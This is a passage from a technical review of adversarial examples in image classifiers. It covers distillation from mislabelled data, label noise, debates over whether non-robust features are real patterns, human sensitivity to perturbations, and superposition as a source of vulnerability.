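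Wallace showed that distillation can work even when every label is wrong and the images are unaltered. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave 63.1% test accuracy. He then labelled all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 that were mislabelled. A new network trained only on those images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

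Wallace got a stranger result by labelling photographs of clothing with an MNIST digit classifier, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained on these labelled photographs recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits, and 94.5% after he rescaled the brightness of the photographs to match the digits.

In a third demonstration, Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit them, and then trained a second network on the first one's adversarial examples. The second network got 23 of the 32 original labels right. Because those labels were random, the adversarial examples here transmitted what the first network had memorised.

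Engstrom and colleagues replied that the relabelling experiment works across different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, as they had hypothesised. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network might have linked green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labelled a horse on grass "frog". A new network would learn the same link, which helps on the test set because frogs often appear against green.

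This is a good answer for CIFAR-10. Memorised labels would explain Wallace's result on 32 points, because he tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised, but they would not help with test pictures that neither network had seen. The choice of labels also favours Ilyas and colleagues. Wallace's wrong labels are informative, since a network's mistakes follow real resemblances between classes. In the fixed-target set the labels follow a mechanical rule, so anything that leads the new network back to the true classes has to come through the perturbation.

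Engstrom and colleagues also considered whether a network could be reconstructed from any large set of pictures it had labelled. A modest number of points is enough for a linear classifier, but earlier researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran's set is a more direct counterexample. The attacked network gives nearly all of those pictures their assigned labels, as it does with PGD examples, but a new network trained on them does not reproduce its decisions. "Distillation" therefore describes how information passes from one network to another, but doesn't explain why PGD perturbations carry that information and Nakkiran's do not.

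Some recent evidence on transfer also makes it harder to explain adversarial examples purely by properties of neural networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) made FGSM and PGD examples on the neural network VGG16 and tested them on older kinds of classifier, such as nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees. These classifiers received as input only a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each picture. Across them and one shallow neural network, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. This doesn't by itself prove that the classifiers respond to the same predictive pattern, because the perturbations could just degrade the edges.

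### Vulnerability from label noise and overfitting

Nakkiran also built a problem whose data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either white, with every value at +1, or black, with every value at −1. Every value also gets random noise of at most 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses overall brightness is robust to L-infinity changes of up to 0.9, because no value changes sign.

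He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 could then flip the network's answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Nakkiran's explanation is that the network first learns the brightness rule and then has to change it to fit the mislabelled pictures. A mislabelled white picture differs from the other white pictures only in its noise, so the network can fit its label only by reacting strongly to noise. As a crude calculation, suppose the network detects the roughly 500 mislabelled white pictures with a single weighted sum of the pixel noise, where the weights are those pictures' noise patterns added together. The noise in a mislabelled picture then raises the sum by about 10 on average. An attacker who moves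 every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises it by about 32, which is enough to make even a correctly labelled picture look like one of the memorised exceptions. A ResNet-18 will memorise in a more complicated way, but its output must also change steeply with the input.

A network can therefore be vulnerable without relying on a predictive pattern. The pixel noise doesn't help predict the labels of new pictures, but the network learned to use it anyway, which makes it vulnerable. This requires both wrong labels, which give the network exceptions to memorise, and pixel noise, which lets it distinguish those exceptions.

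Overfitting in a broader sense can cause vulnerability even when the labels are right. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in a simple model of data, robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of classifier. In the case that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the input's dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square root is about 55, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

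Ilyas and colleagues see no conflict between their account and Schmidt and colleagues' model. Discarding non-robust features leaves less information in each picture, so training should require more pictures. But they point out that, in the model, adversarial examples can't stand in for training examples of the opposite class unless the attacker is so strong that no robust classifier exists. Too little data therefore doesn't explain the relabelling result.

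Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the black-and-white problem as a demonstration of what such theories predict. They also took it as support for their own view that the dataset matters, because ordinary networks trained on the same pictures without label noise or overfitting do not become vulnerable. It's hard to say how much of this applies to photographs, because Nakkiran's problem has a trivially easy rule and many wrong labels, and it doesn't measure how much memorised noise contributes to the vulnerability of a CIFAR-10 network.

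### Trouble with the definition

The black-and-white problem does contain non-robust features under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, but Nakkiran takes this as a reason to call the definition vacuous. One such feature follows the brightness rule but gives the opposite answer whenever any pixel value lies outside the range that the noise can produce. On the real data it is identical to the brightness rule, so it is just as useful, but an attacker can reverse it by pushing one pixel slightly out of range. The same change can be made to any robust feature on any dataset, so finding a "useful, non-robust feature" in this sense reveals nothing about the data.

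Goh's contaminated feature, which mixes a robust predictive pattern with a non-robust useless one, shows that the definition of a useful non-robust feature is similarly loose. He also looked for better candidates in the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He took the main directions in which the images vary and plotted how useful and how robust each was on its own. None was both useful and non-robust, and the fine-grained, high-frequency directions scored low on both measures. But adding many of the weak, non-robust directions together, each with the sign that agreed with the label, gave one feature that was useful and non-robust. Goh thought this combined feature was closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and he said that finding a definition that separates it from contamination was an open problem.

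Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the framework mainly to describe and predict their experiments, which do rule out contamination. But the claim then depends on which features trained networks learn, so any useful test has to involve trained networks.

### How often standard attacks find bugs

Crawford and colleagues built such a test. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. They measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average output, then divided that by the typical difference in output between natural pictures of the original and target classes. A score of 1 means the attack changed the output as much as replacing the picture with a real one of the target class. A score near 0 means the attack barely changed the output, which marks it as a bug.

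On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the share of successful PGD examples that scored below 0.05 depended heavily on the L-infinity budget:

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The cut-off is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum. With a cut-off of 0.10, the shares are 64.3% at the smallest budget and 0.2% at the largest, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. Bugs seem to need smaller changes than predictive features do, but once the budget is large enough to reverse predictive features, PGD mostly reverses them. An adversarially trained network showed the same switch at a much larger budget. At 8/255, 26.1% of the successful attacks on it still scored below 0.05, and the share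 fell to 2.3% only at 32/255.

The two kinds also respond differently to random changes in the attacked picture. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases. The loss also had much sharper dips around examples from Nakkiran's attack than around PGD examples or natural pictures.

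A score based on transfer can confuse bugs with features. The four comparison networks share the attacked network's architecture and training pictures, so a fault common to all five, such as memorising the same wrong labels, would count as a feature. A predictive pattern that only one of the networks learned would count as a bug. Nakkiran's ensemble has the same limitation, though his training results don't depend on transfer alone.

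The sharp dips suggested a way to remove bugs separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. When Crawford and colleagues used it, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 at 1/255 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The average L2 change needed to alter the predictive features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

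So both kinds of adversarial example exist, and at the usual perturbation budgets, standard attacks on ordinary networks mostly find the kind that transfers. This supports the modest version of the original claim, that removing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. The network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation still had a robust accuracy of only 0.6% at 8/255, even with most of its bugs gone.

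## Whether non-robust features are real patterns or artefacts of training

In the relabelling experiments, new networks learned from perturbations that earlier networks had produced, and they classified ordinary pictures fairly well. All these networks learned from labelled pictures in much the same way, so a pattern they all pick up could come from how such networks process pictures rather than from the objects in them. The pattern is real in a weak sense either way, because ρ(f) above zero is a fact about the data. The dispute is about a stronger sense of "real", in which the pattern should also help other learning methods, be visible to other observers, or hold outside the dataset.

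### Artefacts that predict

People discussing adversarial examples tend to sort patterns into signal and noise. In the philosophy of science paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that this leaves out a third category, the artefact, which is a pattern that is useful for prediction but isn't a feature of the thing observed.

His simplest example is lens flare. When a camera points towards a bright light, reflections inside the lens leave spots and rings on the photograph. The flare carries good information about the light's position and strength, so a classifier could use it to identify sunny scenes correctly, even in new photographs. But the rings' appearance depends as much on the lens as on the sun, and a person at the scene without a camera would not see them.

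An artefact of this kind could pass the relabelling test. Suppose all networks of one type turn some regularity in natural images into the same odd internal signal. A network trained on perturbations that trigger the signal would learn to use it and then do well on natural test images, which also trigger it.

Buckner doesn't conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real features of the plumage, so a pattern can be real even if people can't see it. (He takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, which is not how Ilyas and colleagues define it. In the two-feature example, x₂ was non-robust and perfectly easy to understand.)

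Buckner proposes two tests for whether a pattern is an artefact. The first is triangulation, which means looking for the same pattern with methods that differ as much as possible. The second is intervention, which means checking whether acting on the pattern changes the thing it predicts. Sunlight flickering through the trees of a certain forest used to give Buckner a migraine aura, a spreading, jagged blind spot. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but removing it with medication would not have changed the forest. If a network found an inscrutable pattern in proteins and biologists could use it to produce the folds they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact can depend on one's purpose, since a film director may want lens flares in the picture.

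### Usefulness to other training methods

Triangulation is the easier test to run on image networks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a version of it with four training methods:

- Supervised learning fits the labels.
- Contrastive learning uses no labels. It trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures.
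- Masked-image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds random noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

The last three are called self-supervised because their training signal comes from the pictures themselves. To measure whether such a network has learned anything useful for classification, researchers freeze it and use labels to train a linear classifier on its internal activations.

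Li and colleagues treat a feature g as a filter that turns a picture into another picture containing only that feature. The usefulness U(g, T) of g to a training method T is the accuracy of the linear classifier after T has trained a network on the filtered pictures. Since some methods do better than others even on ordinary pictures, they divide by the accuracy that the same method reaches without the filter, and then take the worst result over all the methods:

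cross-method usefulness of g = min over T of [ U(g, T) / U(all features, T) ].

The experiments used robust and non-robust training sets in place of an actual filter, building them from supervised networks with the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case score was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the worst-case scores were 0.672 and 0.134, respectively. Supervised learning on the Tiny-ImageNet sets gave scores that were much closer together, 0.880 and 0.645, while diffusion training gave 0.861 and 0.141.

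Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to respond to it. The comparison goes too far, because ordinary test pictures don't contain a backdoor mark, but networks trained on non-robust features can still classify them. The scores also don't fall to the level of guessing. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so a score of 0.307 would amount to guessing only if the method reached 33% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The score of 0.134 on Tiny-ImageNet would amount to guessing only if that accuracy were below 4%.

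Taking the minimum is also a strict standard. If one of the observers is a person with ordinary colour vision, the contrasts in a bird's plumage that people can't see score close to zero, however informative they are to the bird. A low minimum shows that at least one method fails to use the pattern, but not whether the pattern is absent from the objects or that method can't detect it.

### Whether the extraction biased the comparison

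The non-robust features came from supervised networks, which may partly explain why they suited supervised learning best. It can't be the whole explanation, because the robust features also came from supervised networks and carried over well. But Li and colleagues let the pixels change without restriction when making the robust pictures, and allowed an L2 change of only 0.5 when making the non-robust ones. A robust picture can therefore come to look like its label, while a non-robust picture is a random photograph of something else with a faint pattern on top.

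The size of a pattern matters to a method that never sees labels. An L2 change of 0.5, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, has a mean square of about 0.00008. The values have a variance of about 0.06, so the pattern makes up roughly one part in 750 of what a masked-image network has to reconstruct. Learning the pattern would barely reduce that network's reconstruction error, even if the pattern predicted the label perfectly, but it could greatly reduce a supervised network's classification loss.

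Li and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, which helps with this problem. They extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks and trained new networks on those. Starting from random noise, they obtained these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
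| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The first row is the best evidence in the paper. A supervised network is trained on the labels, so it should use any feature that predicts them, but it reached only 18.7% with features that gave a new contrastive network 60.0%. The gap was smaller when the researchers started from random photographs instead of noise, at 22.2% against 41.8%. The second row is weak evidence, since masked-image features barely help even a masked-image network.

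The training method strongly influences which fragile patterns a network learns to use, although the extraction bias probably makes this influence look larger than it is. This does not show that the patterns are not real, because a pattern that helps a new contrastive network classify natural photographs predicts something about those photographs.

### How robust the robust sets are

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to retest the moderate robustness that Ilyas and colleagues got from ordinary training on the robust set. For supervised training, they found 18.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.9%. Robust accuracy was 12.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but that budget is larger, since it permits an L2 change of up to 0.87. The result also depends on routine training details such as random flips and crops. In a separate comparison, the counterpart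 of the 18.9% network reached 19.5% with them and only 8.2% without them.

Other combinations did much worse. When the robust dataset was made from a network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 3.5% after supervised training, 2.7% after masked-image training and 0.2% after contrastive training. Li and colleagues infer that data alone can't make a network robust, and that the "robust features" are not robust across training methods.

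The first inference seems right for the datasets built so far. The second again has a problem with labels, because the procedure leaves the fragile patterns in the pictures and only breaks their connection with the label. That makes the patterns useless to a supervised learner, but a contrastive network trains without labels, so the procedure doesn't stop it from learning them. An attacker can then exploit them once a linear classifier is added to the network.

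### Attacks across training methods

If each training method has its own fragile features, adversarial examples should transfer poorly between methods, and Li and colleagues found that they do. Attacks transferred easily between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Part of the barrier comes from how the attack is designed. In a further CIFAR-10 test, classification accuracy was 78.5% without an attack and 70.3% under perturbations that raised the full contrastive loss. Li and colleagues then simplified the loss so that the attack only pushed the network's representation of the picture away from its original value, and accuracy fell to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced accuracy to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods is not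 absolute.

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts the internal features of transformers trained by contrastive and masked-image methods, and reports that its perturbations transfer very well to other models. This transfer would also be hard to explain if the models' features were fully separate. But it does not show that the perturbations carry a shared predictive pattern, because disrupting an image's features is easier than adding those of another class.

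A network's vulnerability to attack seems to carry over to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared supervised and self-supervised networks on ImageNet, then added linear classifiers to them for other datasets. Networks that lost more accuracy under attack on ImageNet also lost more on the new tasks, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.94 depending on the attack. This is consistent with networks acquiring fragile features during their initial training and keeping them, but the comparison doesn't test whether different training methods produce the same fragile features.

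Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give evidence for a larger contribution from the model in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. To sample the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10.

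They found the same with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions instead of fixed labels. Inputs that strongly matched a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, against about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave the same result. No pattern in the world corresponds to those letters, so the model must be responsible for most of this. However, the samples all began as noise, which already varies in every direction, so the measurement mainly shows that the search didn't have to move the noise far. It is weaker evidence about the patterns that an attacker adds to a real photograph within a small budget.

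### People as another kind of observer

People provide a more independent check than another network, because human vision did not develop by fitting ImageNet labels. Adversarial perturbations normally don't change which class people see, but a sensitive enough test could still detect a weak influence on their judgements.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed pictures to 38 people, who had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the task hard, they showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns. The perturbations had an L-infinity size of 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The researchers created them by attacking ten networks at once, after fitting the networks with a layer that imitates the blurring in the eye.

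A perturbation this large might lower accuracy just by damaging the picture, so as a control the researchers also tested the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright version fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright version, as 22 of 35 participants did in the cat and dog task. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people had to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the class the perturbation was aimed at significantly more than half the time, which damage to the picture alone would not explain.

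In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a first experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. With no time limit, they found a smaller increase for cats and dogs, from 8.9% to 13.5%. They acknowledge that perturbations of this size may work partly by covering informative regions.

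Their main experiments avoid both the brief viewing and the large perturbations. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The attack had pushed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck, even if the photograph showed an omelette. Over perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, their choices agreed with the attack 5 to 7 points more often than the 50% expected by chance. At 2/255 they agreed 52% of the time. A neural network that had not been used to create the attack agreed 85.3% of the time.

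If observers either detected the pattern and answered correctly or simply guessed, people would have detected it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. The averages would look the same if the pattern had instead slightly influenced every answer, but the researchers did check that a few unusual pictures were not producing the effect.

The 52% figure is reliable because hundreds of people took part. It shows that the perturbation contains some information about the target class that isn't specific to neural networks, which counts against treating the whole pattern as an artefact. It doesn't show that people use the pattern to recognise things, or that a perturbation this small would make them mistake an omelette for a cat.

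It also does not show that people are sensitive to *non-robust* features. In the two-feature example, shifting x₁ by 0.2 hardly harms a classifier, which is why x₁ is robust. But someone who compares two copies of one input, with x₁ shifted up in one and down in the other, can easily tell which is which. People in a side-by-side test may be noticing small shifts in robust features, the same leakage that Goh measured in the relabelled sets. An attack on many networks at once probably makes this more likely, because it favours patterns that all of them share. Consistent with this, Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations from attention-based networks convinced people more than those from convolutional ones, and also followed the edges of objects more closely.

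Forced-choice tests can also exaggerate how similarly people and machines interpret images. In Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people were good at guessing which label a machine had given to a strange image, even when the image looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers attributed much of that agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and to the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Most of those images were not subtle alterations of photographs, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to the side-by-side experiments.

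### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories. Each picture had 150,528 values, and the perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 30, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. Random changes of that size don't disrupt people's perception, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

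When images were perturbed within this limit using a robust ResNet-50, people reported a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people reported that category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on what people reported. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category didn't work within the limit either, so the robust network's perturbations were an unusually efficient way to change what people see.

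If most people now see a bird, "dog" is no longer clearly the right label, so many of these pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They show that people use much of the same information as a robust network. The ordinary network's perturbations failed to have this effect, even though they were about as large as the largest ones in the side-by-side experiments, so people seem to respond to only a small part of what fools ordinary networks.

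The match with robust networks is only partial. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same disruption. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

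The chance-level figures are less of a problem than they look, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers. Exactly one agreed with each person, so the average agreement had to be 50% whatever people chose. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

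## Interference between features that share dimensions

The dispute over non-robust features is about which patterns a network learns. Some interpretability researchers look instead at how the network stores them. They suspect that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the overlap. This could make a network fragile even if every pattern it stored were robust in the data.

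A layer with m neurons turns each input into m numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. Researchers who study this interference usually assume that the network represents a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in that space. The more fur there is, the further the point moves in that direction. In this section, "feature" means a property represented in this way, but "non-robust feature" still means a fragile, predictive pattern in the data.

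### Why sparse features can share dimensions

A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to each other, and a network can read each of these without disturbing the others. If the layer stores more than m features, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

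*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. A single number is positive when feature A is present and negative when feature B is. A ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can then read A from the number and B from its negative. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present in half of all inputs, that happens in a quarter of inputs, but if each is present in 5%, it happens in one input in 400. As the features become rarer, the ReLU readout becomes almost perfect, whereas a purely linear readout always misses at least half of each feature's variance.

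Features that are absent from most inputs are called sparse, and sparsity makes sharing worthwhile. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this with small networks that compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when the features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

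A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to one another also produce such neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons.

### How small leaks add up

Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions stores 100 features, each as a direction of length 1. The overlap between two directions is their inner product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.2, however the network arranges the directions. Suppose also that every overlap is exactly 0.2 in size, some positive and some negative.

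If an ordinary input activates two features at strength 1, the readout of a third, absent feature is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.4 from every readout and applying a ReLU, but this also reduces the readout of a feature present at full strength to 0.6.

An attacker starts from a blank input and picks an absent feature as the target. They change each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, upwards if its overlap with the target is positive and downwards if it is negative. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the target's reading, for a total of 0.99. After the subtraction the reading is 0.59, almost exactly what it would be if the target were present. If the directions were chosen at random, the total interference would typically be about 0.1, and the subtraction would remove it.

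This is the same sum as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, where many small effects add up in the same direction. They took the small weights as given, but here the weights arise because the model has fewer dimensions than features. Elhage and colleagues note that sharing dimensions remains the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited training data, so more data would not remove these weights.

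The damage from leaks depends on the norm used to limit the attack. In this layer, an L-infinity attack can shift the target by about 20 times the budget through leaks alone, while an L2 attack can shift it by only twice the budget. When n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, an L2 attacker can shift the target by at most √(n/m) times the budget, including any change to the target's own input. The maximum squared error is therefore proportional to n/m, the number of features per dimension.

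### Interventions in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with L2 perturbations one-tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks often failed on very sparse inputs, where most ReLUs output zero and give no gradient, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. The arithmetic predicts roughly this increase, so the more notable result is that the ReLU and the learned biases did not prevent it. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much their results apply to adversarial examples in practice.

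In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the idea by training 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. Their main attack added a little random noise and then took a single gradient step, which is closer to the usual attacks. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored pairs of features in opposite directions.

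Making features sparser changes the data as well as how the network stores features, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should work against their result, because rarer features leave fewer ReLUs active for an attacker to use. They also intervened on robustness, by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and, at a given sparsity, stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

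The robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so Gorton and Lewis conjectured that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount. Elhage and colleagues, who had briefly tried adversarial training, had to use attack vectors 80% as long as the input vector to eliminate superposition entirely. Networks can evidently become more robust while keeping some features in superposition.

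None of these networks classifies anything. "Vulnerability" here means reconstruction error, and there is no label for the attack to change.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. Elimadi used the same 100-feature design and counted a feature as dropped when the length of its column in W fell below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, but Elimadi chose those levels because the difference appears there. When features are much denser, both kinds of network drop most of them, and when they are much sparser, both keep them all.

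To test which features adversarial training removes, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of 70 others by 0.2, and called the smaller ones non-robust. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. An ordinary network dropped none at the two sparser levels. The remaining 30 features still shared 20 dimensions, so adversarial training reduced superposition but did not eliminate it.

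The match is impressive, but the design almost guarantees it. A small feature contributes about 1/900 as much to the squared error as a large one, so dropping it adds the least error. At the sparsest level, the attacker's L2 budget works out at about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a small feature can take. The small features are fragile, but Ilyas and colleagues were interested in patterns that are fragile *and* help to predict a label, which is why ordinary training favours them. This task has no labels, so the small features can't be predictive in that sense. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and says the idea still needs testing on real networks.

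### Attacks on classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification directly. In their synthetic task, each input contains some numbers for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest total. The network compresses the input into m numbers, where m is smaller than k, and uses them to compute a score for each class. It still classifies more than 95% of inputs correctly. Anyone can recompute the correct label after an attack and check whether the altered input is a real adversarial example.

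Let W_e be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_c be the direction along which the network reads class c. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the scores of a target class t and the source class s by (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ. For a given L2 length, the change is largest when

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s).

A perturbation along w_t − w_s, the difference between the directions for classes t and s, also changes the scores of other classes whose directions overlap with it. Each class's score changes in proportion to the dot product of its direction with w_t − w_s. If all the class directions were at right angles, only the scores for s and t would change.

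PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Random perturbations scored about 0. The match is limited evidence about superposition, because the formula gives the gradient of the score gap in any linear network, with or without superposition, and PGD follows gradients.

The experiments that change the amount of room are more informative. When m equalled k, the researchers made 1,000 attempts and found no adversarial examples. Whenever a perturbation changed the network's answer, it had changed the correct label too. With less room, robust accuracy fell steeply:

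| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Stevinson and colleagues attribute the fall along each row to superposition at a fixed capacity. But adding classes also makes the task harder, because the correct answer has more competitors. A cleaner control kept the layer crowded but forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's numbers.

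The researchers then trained vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they looked at the eight classes other than the original and the resulting one, and compared how their scores shifted with the shifts that the overlaps would predict. Turning a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The correlation between actual and predicted shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of this correlation is unavoidable with two dimensions, because ten scores determined by two numbers can't all move independently. The same trend appeared without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used.

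The overlaps shape the attack, but they may not be why it succeeds. Increasing the dimensions from two to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a symptom of low capacity. It is also evidence against overlap in the final layer as the main cause, since removing most of that overlap barely improved robustness. Earlier layers might be responsible, but the comparison didn't vary those. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and say it isn't necessary.

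### Sparse autoencoders as a substitute measure

The researchers chose the features in the toy networks, so they could count them. Nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on photographs. To approximate one, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Training either penalises the autoencoder for using too many directions at once or limits it to a fixed number per input. Researchers hope that the learned directions are the features the original network uses.

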